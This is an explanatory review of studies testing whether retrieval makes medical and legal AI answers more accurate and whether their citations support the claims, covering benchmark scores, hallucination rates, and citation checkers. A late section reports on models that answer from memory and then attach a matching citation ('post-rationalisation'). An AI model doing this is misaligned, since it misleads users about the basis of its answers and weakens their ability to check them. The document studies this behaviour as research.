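On MedQA, all three general models beat OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). The general models also had search tools enabled in every run, so this result does not show that memory beats retrieval. The study did not assess the quality of the systems' citations, and the systems did not differ significantly in how often clinicians flagged an answer as harmful or hallucinated.

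The clinical tools seem to have lost points mainly because their answers were incomplete or unclear. OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, at 2.84. Among the notes that raters left on its low-scoring answers, 15 mentioned missing clinical content, 13 poor organisation, 12 the omission of something important for safety, and only 4 a factual error. These counts are rough, since notes were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. Whether that counts against it depends on how many of those questions it would have answered wrongly.

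Peer reviewers objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench and that the original study used an OpenAI model to grade answers, including those of another OpenAI model. The researchers replaced the grader with a panel of three models, but these were the same general models they were testing. One reviewer also warned that the models might have seen the public test questions in training. In response, the researchers added the NYU questions, which had never been public, and agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as the main evidence. All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, although their ratings of individual answers often differed by a point.

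Another objection was that the researchers typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but sent them to the general models through an API, a direct connection for software. A website may add hidden instructions or shorten answers. The researchers replied that the clinical tools offered no public API.

After publication, OpenEvidence called for a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, according to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that the team had followed the journal's disclosure policies and stood by the results.

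*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng et al., 2026) compared OpenEvidence with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Its 149 physicians judged pairs of answers to 620 real clinical questions and 187 from HealthBench, without knowing which system had written each answer. OpenEvidence came first on all five measures, including accuracy and completeness, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*. None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians, as Spichak reports.

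The two studies may disagree partly because they used different questions. Vishwanath and colleagues used questions that clinicians had asked a GPT chatbot, while the 620 questions in the other study came from OpenEvidence users. People tend to take a question to the tool they expect to answer it well, so each set may favour the kind of system it came from. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

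### The NOHARM benchmark

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result. It measures how much harm could follow if a doctor acted on an AI system's advice. In the first version, a clinical retrieval product called AMBOSS LiSA led narrowly with 62.3%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 59.9%, according to ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions*. AMBOSS had no lead on severe errors, with 11.9 per 100 cases compared with 11.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to PPC Land.

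Wu and colleagues released a much larger version in mid-2026. It has 100 cases based on written requests for advice that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus 1,000 variants with details changed in ways that should not affect the advice. For each case, physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The main score combines precision, the share of a system's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that it recommended:

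score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both parts give more weight to actions with more serious consequences. A severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one.

The four clinical retrieval products, AMBOSS LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health, had the lowest rates of severe error, and as a group they outscored the four best general models. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) names the four products and reports a severe-error rate of 2.9% of cases for AMBOSS's own. The worst system in the main comparison had a rate of 24.6%, and doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026), a post on the blog of one of the winning companies, lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 among the general models.

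The clinical products' advice also changed less when irrelevant details of a case changed. But these results don't show that retrieval caused the clinical products' lead. Asking for complete recommendations raised the general models' scores and lowered the clinical products' scores, probably because the products' built-in instructions already asked for something similar. Those instructions can't explain the whole lead, since the clinical products stayed ahead as a group even when the general models were given the extra request. Differences in the underlying models or in any further training by the companies may also contribute.

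The benchmark also offers some support for the complaint about testing through websites. Whenever the researchers had results for a clinical product tested both by hand and through an API, the product scored lower by hand. The tests took place at slightly different times, so product updates may explain some of the difference.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Even if retrieval reduces these errors, citations do little to help doctors notice the ones that remain, because an answer cites sources only for the claims it includes.

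### When retrieval helps

For retrieval to help, the corpus has to contain the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found the largest gain on a set of questions that experts had written from PubMed articles. Searching PubMed raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on these questions from 21.7 to 27.4, while searching Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer site, lowered it to 20.1. On the other six sets of open-ended questions, retrieval usually changed the score by less than a point, whichever corpus the system searched. The drug-label study by Rayeed and colleagues also found a gain when the label stated the fact.

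Changing the search method seems to matter less than improving the query and removing bad results. Kim and colleagues tried an older keyword method and a newer embedding model, and neither was consistently better than MedCPT. Filtering results and rewriting queries helped with all three. In *When Cases Get Rare*, GPT-5.2 scored 77.0 with keyword search and 76.8 with a neural retriever. Supplying three reports instead of one raised the keyword score to 81.2, but supplying five didn't raise it further.

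Retrieval can add little when a question covers material the model learned in training, so the type of question matters. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* tested models with 4 billion weights on exam questions. Switching from a general model to one trained on medical text raised accuracy by 6.8 points, while adding textbook passages gave neither model a significant gain. The study suggests that the medical model had already learned much of what the textbooks contained, although small models may also struggle to use the passages.

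Retrieval gives better results when the answer is in specialised documents. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) describes earlier expert evaluations in ophthalmology and in assessing patients before surgery, where retrieval reduced hallucinations and improved factual accuracy. The pharmacist's tramadol question is another example. When a question depends on an image, retrieved text can distract a model from it. In one example from *PetQA* (2026), a test of veterinary knowledge, irrelevant passages led a model to ignore the picture and make the wrong diagnosis.

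Stronger models usually have less to gain from retrieval because they make fewer mistakes. *RAG-X* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which retrieval multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 1.35. That would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 90% to 92%. On MedQA there is almost nothing left to gain, since Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, according to TechTarget.

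A strong model can still lack a particular fact, which is why GPT-5.2 gained as much from retrieval on rare cases as far weaker models did. Models of similar strength also don't always respond to retrieval in the same way. Retrieval improved factual accuracy for 12 of the 18 models that *PetQA* tested on text questions. Gemma-2-27B had one of the largest gains, while the smaller Gemma-2-9B got worse. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that developers try retrieval on a small set of their own questions before deciding whether to use it.

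## Whether retrieval makes legal answers more accurate

Legal research should suit retrieval well, because lawyers have to cite authority for what they assert and companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters already run huge databases of cases and statutes. But a passage can match a question's wording and still not apply, because it comes from the wrong state, interprets a different statute or only reports what the losing side argued. Some legal questions also have no settled answer in any document.

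In law, too, few studies cleanly test the first premise, that retrieval makes answers correct more often. Most compare whole products, or one retrieval system with another.

### Commercial research tools in 2024

Vendors of legal research tools once claimed that retrieval nearly eliminated hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) tested such claims by putting 202 questions to three retrieval products and to GPT-4 answering from memory. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick ones the tools got wrong.

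The set contained 80 general research questions, 70 about a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that rested on a false premise. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim or did not apply. An accurate summary of a case from the wrong state was therefore a hallucination, although computer scientists would usually call it grounded. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers that gave no source for their main claims.

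The vendors' promises depended on a narrower meaning of "hallucination-free", which required only that a citation lead to a real document. When Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. The retriever probably matched the name and the word "judge", since the plaintiff was William Luther and the short court order uses "judge" nine times.

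Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, gave incomplete answers to 18% and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, answered 42% accurately, gave incomplete answers to 25% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on slightly more than one question in six, but answered 19% accurately and gave incomplete answers to 62%. Its corpus contained practice guides written by the company's own lawyers, but no cases or statutes.

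Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21% of its complete answers, Westlaw's tool in 44% and Ask Practical Law AI in nearly half.

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three products. Westlaw's tool also appeared to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two is about as close as the study comes to testing one model with and without retrieval. The result only weakly supports the first premise. Magesh and colleagues had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess. Among questions that received a direct answer, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, so much of their advantage seems to have come from answering less often.

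These figures come from tests run between March and May 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that both companies have since released newer products. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower rate. The 2024 test questions were deliberately hard, so the results did not measure how often the tools failed in everyday use. Newer products still make mistakes. In April 2026 a US appeals court found false quotations in a brief prepared with Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, although the cited authorities were real.

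### Why the tools failed

The products listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare each hallucinated answer with its sources and infer what had gone wrong. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. Some hallucinations had more than one cause.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
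|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not legally apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI failed most often at the search step. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. Other searches failed because finding the right source required legal reasoning first. One question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence law.

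In the second group, the tool cited law that governs a different matter. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule by citing a case about deadlines in tax court. This group also includes citations to cases that a later court has overruled.

Westlaw's tool usually had relevant documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. In one answer, it stated that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game *Second Life*. The passage it cited only described an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker. This kind of error is hard to catch because the case exists, concerns the right subject and contains nearly the same words, so a lawyer would have to notice that those words came from the defendant and not the court.

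### Law students working with the tools

A lawyer can correct a tool's mistakes or add new ones, so grading the finished work is also useful. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues did this in a randomised trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026). Law students completed six assignments: a client email, a legal memo, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion, a persuasive letter and an analysis of a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit). Each student did two without AI, two with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI and two with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

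Accounts differ on how many students took part. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, gives 127, as do two news reports on the March 2025 working paper. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, published by Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the journal version, whose abstract doesn't state a number. The figure of 127 is better supported, at least for the working paper. The results in this table are from that paper, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

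| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of six assignments | – | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations in submitted work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Quality was the average of blind grades for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. The journal version reports that productivity (quality divided by minutes worked) rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments.

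If all 127 students finished, each column covers 254 assignments. That gives 1.2 hallucinations per 100 assignments with Vincent AI, 1.6 without AI and 4.3 with o1-preview. The difference between Vincent AI and no AI is small enough to be chance. The gap between the two tools is stronger evidence of a real difference. If both had the same underlying rate and the hallucinations were independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

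Fewer hallucinations did not mean more accurate work overall. Law360 reports that accuracy grades did not rise much on any assignment students did with Vincent AI, and fell on one. The only clear gain came with o1-preview, on an assignment where students analysed a single document, the complaint, so nobody had to search for the right text. In the medical results, too, the gains were largest when researchers gave the model the right report.

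The trial cannot isolate the effect of retrieval. Its registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), lists GPT-4o as the model behind Vincent AI, so the two tools used different models. Vincent AI also supplied ready-made prompts. The students timed themselves. The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, several weeks after it ended, so the registration offers little protection against choosing outcomes afterwards.

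The students thought Vincent AI helped more with quality and o1-preview helped more with speed, but the graders found larger gains in quality from o1-preview.

### Legal databases against the open web

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT with three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about US law. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. ChatGPT also used retrieval, searching the web by default, while legal products often search only their own databases.

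Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the overall score, authoritativeness (whether the answer cited relevant and valid sources) for 40%, and presentation for 10%. The legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT for authoritativeness, a difference of 2.4 points in the overall score.

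In this test, a legal database improved the citations but not the answers. Even so, a reader can check a claim more easily against a statute than against a web page that paraphrases it. ChatGPT had better citations only on questions that needed the most recent guidance.

On eight questions, ChatGPT reported that it could not find the right document but answered from memory anyway, which sometimes earned partial credit. A lawyer using such an answer needs to notice that it isn't based on a source.

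The four AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers. The lawyers may have lost points because their shorter answers left out parts of the reference answer. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, particularly where the work required context or judgement.

The test was easier than real research in one important way, because each question specified which jurisdiction to search. This removed one of the main sources of error in the 2024 tools. On the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, though ChatGPT's was no lower.

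The choice of products also limits the study. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and it has a customer relationship with at least one participant. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part. The answers date from July 2025, so all four products have probably changed.

### How much depends on the search

Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, tried to separate the retriever's mistakes from the model's. They split a reference work on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria into 4,876 passages, then wrote 100 difficult questions, each based on one passage. They ran every combination of three retrievers and two models, and a third step graded each answer on three yes-or-no measures:

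- Correctness: does the answer agree with the reference answer?
- Groundedness: do the retrieved passages support the answer?
- Retrieval accuracy: did the retriever find the passage on which the question was based?

Together, these measures show where an answer went wrong. An answer that the passages don't support is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. If the passages support an answer but it is incorrect, Butler and Butler call it a retrieval error when the retriever missed the key passage and a reasoning error when the retriever found it.

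This definition of "hallucination" is almost the opposite of the one Magesh and colleagues used in their 2024 study. A false answer that faithfully follows an irrelevant passage is a retrieval error here, but they would call it a hallucination. A true answer with no citation is a hallucination here if no retrieved passage supports it, but they would call it incomplete.

| Retriever | Key passage found | Correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct, GPT-5.2 | Unsupported, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unsupported, GPT-5.2 |
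|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% | 5% | 3% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% | 8% | 18% |

Changing the embedding model from OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large to Kanon 2 Embedder raised average correctness by 17.5 points, from 76.5% to 94.0%. Changing the generative model from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it by only 1.6 points. Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval is the main influence on legal RAG performance.

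They also have a commercial interest in that conclusion, since both work for Isaacus, which sells Kanon 2 Embedder. They have released their data and code, so others can check the result, but they chose the test conditions. For instance, they worded the questions to share as few words as possible with the relevant passages. This favors a retriever that is good at matching legal meaning, and its lead might shrink on questions that use the source's terms. The two models were also about equally strong, so choosing one over the other could make little difference.

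The retrieval measure understates what the weaker retrievers found. Text Embedding 3 Large found the key passage for 52 of the 100 questions, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 correctly using its results. At least 25 correct answers came without that passage. Only 4 of the 100 answers lacked support, so at least 21 of those 25 must have relied on other passages that contained the answer.

GPT-5.2's unsupported answers, by contrast, rose from 3% with the best retriever to 18% with the worst, which suggests that it filled gaps from memory when the search was poor. All six systems used retrieval, so the study can't show how either model would have done without it.

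In the medical study by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, no retriever was consistently better than the others. The results may differ because the Victorian corpus always contained the answer, so a better search could find it.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A hallucination rate can mean the share of claims that are hallucinated or the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. The second rate can be more than ten times the first. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) report both rates for eight systems, using 149 English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 French ones about Luxembourg's civil code. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it.

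On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search made an average of 17.9 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims failed, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one failed claim.

Simple probability explains most of the difference. If each claim fails with probability p, independently of the others, it holds up with probability 1 − p. All n claims in an answer hold up with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is:

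1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.985^17.9 ≈ 24%

The table applies the same formula to other systems that used keyword search.

| Model and body of law | Claims per answer | Claims that failed | Predicted share of answers with an error | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5, civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4, GDPR | 13.5 | 2.9% | 33% | 30.9% |
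| Llama-3.1-8B, civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 70% | 45.8% |

The formula predicts too many flawed answers because errors cluster. One irrelevant passage can make several claims in the same answer fail without affecting other answers. GPT-5's 51 failed claims about the GDPR fell in only 30 answers, half of which had more than one failed claim. Variation in answer length lowers the observed share of flawed answers further. The clustering is stronger than the first row suggests, because the 1.5% appears to be an average of each answer's failure rate. Pooling all the claims gives a failure rate of about 1.9%, which would predict that 29% of answers are flawed.

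Each claim in a long answer must therefore be extremely reliable. For an answer with 18 claims to have only a 5% chance of containing an error, each claim could have no more than about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. A shorter answer is safer by this measure, unless it leaves out an exception that the user needs.

Length also helps to explain the 2024 results. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If the risk per word were the same, lengthening the Lexis+ AI answers to 350 words would raise the hallucination rate among its complete answers from 21% to about 31%. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length explains only part of the gap.

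Das and colleagues also show that the choice of model can matter a great deal when the models differ in strength. On the civil code, with the same keyword search, replacing Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-5 cut the share of flawed answers from 45.8% to 8.3%. No retriever was better in every case. Switching from keyword search to the embedding model E5 raised GPT-5's share of flawed answers on the GDPR from 20.1% to 36.2%, but lowered Llama's on the civil code from 45.8% to 32.1%.

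These rates are approximate. The study also gives a strict count, which includes only contradicted claims and so should never be higher than the broader count. But for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict rate was 16.6% of answers, twice the broader rate of 8.3%, so the two counts must rest on different checks. The researchers call for legal experts to review the labels.

### Questions that rest on a false premise

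One question in the study asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR contains no such requirement, and a good answer has to say so. Retrieval may not help much here, because laws rarely list the duties they don't impose. A search will find real passages about assessments and safeguards, which a model can combine into a convincing description of a rule that doesn't exist.

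The main set had only 13 questions with false premises, and GPT-5 with keyword search handled all of them without hallucinating. Das and colleagues then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions from a legal expert, many more of which had false premises. This time the same system hallucinated on 30.8% of the false-premise questions about the GDPR, about twice its rate of 15.6% on general GDPR questions. False premises made little difference on the civil code, where it hallucinated on 32.3% of the false-premise questions and 30.8% of the general ones.

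The older GPT-4 did better when paired with E5, hallucinating on 11.5% of the false-premise questions about the GDPR and 6.5% of those about the civil code. But across all the new questions, GPT-5 contradicted the evidence outright less often than GPT-4 when both used the same retriever.

In the 2024 study, the tools were most accurate on false-premise questions. This may be partly because Magesh and colleagues counted a refusal as correct, for these questions only, if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources. Some of the premises were also easier to reject than a public registry for data protection assessments, which sounds like something a regulator might require. For example, one question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

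Magesh and colleagues consider questions based on a false premise riskiest for people without legal training, including those who represent themselves in court, because they are less likely than lawyers to recognise the error before asking.

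## Whether a citation supports the claim, and whether it shaped the answer

The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested often cited real documents in support of false answers, so a working link proves little. A citation can fail in four ways:

- The source does not exist. A chatbot supports a dose of tramadol with a journal article that nobody wrote.
- The source exists but does not back the claim. The answer gives "300 mg a day" for a patient with poor kidney function and links to the label, which gives 200 mg.
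- The source backs the claim but is weak evidence. The answer recommends a drug and cites a study of 12 patients with no comparison group.
- The source backs the claim but played no part in producing it. The model remembers the 200 mg limit, writes it down and attaches the label because it matches.

Invented and unsupportive sources violate the second premise of the case for retrieval, that the cited passage supports the claim. A source attached after the answer is written violates the third, that the passage shaped the answer. A system could satisfy all five premises and still rely on poor studies. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes one company's response, a feature that rates the strength of each cited study with a version of GRADE, the method used for World Health Organization guidelines.

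Retrieval makes invented sources rarer, because the software can restrict links to documents it has fetched. But those documents can themselves contain fake references, which the software may then repeat. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* reports on an audit that found a medical paper with 18 fake references out of 30, some of which had already reached systematic reviews. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. This matters for medical search tools, which have good reason to favour reviews.

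### Citation precision and recall

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A separate model judges support by checking whether the cited text implies the sentence.

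A sentence scores 1 for recall if the passages it cites, read together, support it, and 0 otherwise. A citation scores 1 for precision if its sentence scores 1 for recall and either the cited passage supports the sentence alone or the sentence's other citations don't support it without that passage.

Suppose a system has retrieved three passages about tramadol. Passage A gives the general ceiling of 400 mg a day. Passage B gives the limit for patients with a clearance below 30 mL/min, which is 200 mg a day with 12 hours between doses. Passage C explains how to store the tablets. The system writes four sentences:

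| Sentence | Passages cited | Supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual maximum is 400 mg of tramadol a day. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| With a clearance of 25 mL/min, the limit is half the usual maximum. | A, B | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| At that clearance, doses should be 12 hours apart. | B, C | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| At that clearance, patients should not take the extended-release form. | B | No | 0 of 1 |

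citation recall = 3 / 4 = 75%

citation precision = (1 + 2 + 1 + 0) / (1 + 2 + 2 + 1) = 4 / 6 ≈ 67%

The sentence about half the usual maximum needs both passages A and B to support it, so both citations count. The storage instructions add no support for the sentence about 12-hour intervals. The last sentence is true, but passage B does not mention the extended-release form, so a pharmacist who opened it could not confirm the claim there.

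Neither measure tests whether the answer is correct. If passage B contained a misprint, an answer that copied it would still get a perfect score. Gao and colleagues tried a trick system that returned the top search result as its answer and cited it. Its citation scores were almost perfect, which is why they scored correctness and fluency separately.

### How often citations fail

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, a tool that checks whether cited sources support a model's statements. The tool checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' responses to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and sources sometimes contradicted the claims. Doctors' independent assessments agreed with the tool's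 findings.

Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. These statements probably cluster in certain responses, because more responses would contain one if they were spread evenly. Failures also clustered in the legal answers that Das and colleagues studied.

These models are now old. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a newer audit by Shin and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search on. The researchers compared all 8,050 references with PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. The reviews averaged about 30 references, so a typical one would contain three or four faulty references if GPT-5.5 wrote it, and about nine if either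 of the other models did.

Only 0.6% of the bad references were pure fabrications. In 77% of cases, the reference carried a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article, so a quick check would find a real number and a working link. The intended article may still support the claim, so these rates are not comparable with SourceCheckup's.

The share of citations that are hallucinated also varies widely between systems. Shi and colleagues, in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, compared six AI systems that write medical research papers and found that it ranged from 2.9% to 36.8%.

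### Whether software can catch unsupported claims

When people don't have time to read every source, another model could check them first. Shin and colleagues tested this on 270 references that experts had already judged. The model caught 60 of the 62 bad references and cleared 98.6% of the good ones, or all but about three.

Deciding whether a long court opinion supports a legal claim is harder than matching a reference to a database. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, test this with PARCEL, a set of 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court, written like the notes lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The researchers had a language model write claims that a decision supports, then alter them. Some altered claims contradict the decision, for example by swapping "affirmed" for "reversed". Others add something plausible that the decision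 never mentions, such as a precedent or the length of a defendant's sentence.

Seven models received each claim with the full decision and labelled the claim as supported, refuted or not found. Accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models were much better at detecting contradictions than missing support. On average they accepted 4.3% of the refuted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address. Llama accepted 48.8% of these unaddressed claims, and Gemini accepted 3.7%.

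A checker can identify a contradiction by finding a particular passage, but has to check the whole document to establish that support is missing. Invented precedents were the hardest to catch, with average accuracy of 72%.

These error rates still leave a checker useful. Suppose 30 of every 100 cited claims lack support, roughly the rate for GPT-4o in the SourceCheckup study. A checker with PARCEL's average error rates would accept about 4.6 of those 30 and 68.5 of the 70 sound claims:

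4.6 / (4.6 + 68.5) ≈ 6%

The share of unsupported claims would fall from 30% to about 6%, or to between 1% and 2% with Gemini 3 Flash's error rates. These figures are only illustrative because they combine medical and legal data. Gemini may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to extract the sample claims from real briefs and it appears to have written the test claims too.

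Some of the remaining errors occurred because the checkers drew on memory as well as the source. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cited only the section of the traffic law that the defendant had violated. Most models marked the claim as supported, apparently from memory of what that section covers. A lawyer might call this reasonable, but the same habit would let a checker approve a claim from memory when the source does not contain it.

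Using several checkers would help, because they made different mistakes. At least three of the seven models were wrong about each of 290 claims, but all seven were wrong about only eight.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can fully support a claim even if the model never relied on the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the statement and the document helped cause the statement. They use "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model answers from memory and then finds a passage to match, which looks the same to the reader as a faithful citation.

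One way to test whether a source shaped the answer is to change the source and ask again. An experimenter could edit the label's kidney limit from 200 mg to 150 mg. If the model still answers "200 mg" and cites the label, its answer didn't come from the passage. If it answers "150 mg", the passage can control the answer, though memory may still have contributed to the original answer, when the model's memory and the label agreed.

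Wallat and colleagues proposed this test but ran a different one, altering another document instead of the cited source. They had Command R+, a model designed for retrieval, answer real search questions with citations. They then copied a few words from a cited statement into another document, where they had no useful context, and asked again. If the model now cited the altered document, it was probably matching words instead of reporting where its answer came from.

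The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a flaw in the 55% figure. If a model already cites a document elsewhere in its answer, it may well cite it again even without the added words. They repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and counted how often it cited each document with and without the added words. For documents it had already cited, the rate was 79% to 90% with the added words and, by definition, 100% without them. The high rate with the added words was therefore not evidence of post-rationalisation.

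Adding four words to a relevant document that the model had not cited made it switch its citation to that document in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on a set of web questions. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, though the article about Ledger was still available.

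Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other developers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. The extra training did not make the citations more faithful. This is unsurprising, since a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model read it or remembered it.

The planting test shows that matching words can attract a citation, but not where the answer came from. The model might have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then cited the wrong one. So the results don't mean that 9% to 15% of ordinary citations are unfaithful, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

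Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other and measured how much this changed its tendency to open a citation bracket.

The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. This suggests the model may produce the answer and decide whether to cite through partly separate processes. The evidence comes from one small model and very simple questions, so larger models may work differently.

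### Whether an unfaithful citation does any harm

For a pharmacist checking one dose, it may not matter how the model arrived at it. If the model answers 200 mg and the label gives the same dose, the label confirms the answer whether or not the model read it. People also sometimes remember a fact and look up a reference for it afterwards.

A model that searches for text to support a remembered answer will find passages that agree with it, even when the answer is wrong for the case and the exception is a few paragraphs away. For example, a model that remembers "400 mg" and looks for a match will find one in section 2.1 of the label. If it had started from the label and the patient's kidney function, it would have had a better chance of noticing the lower limit in section 2.3.

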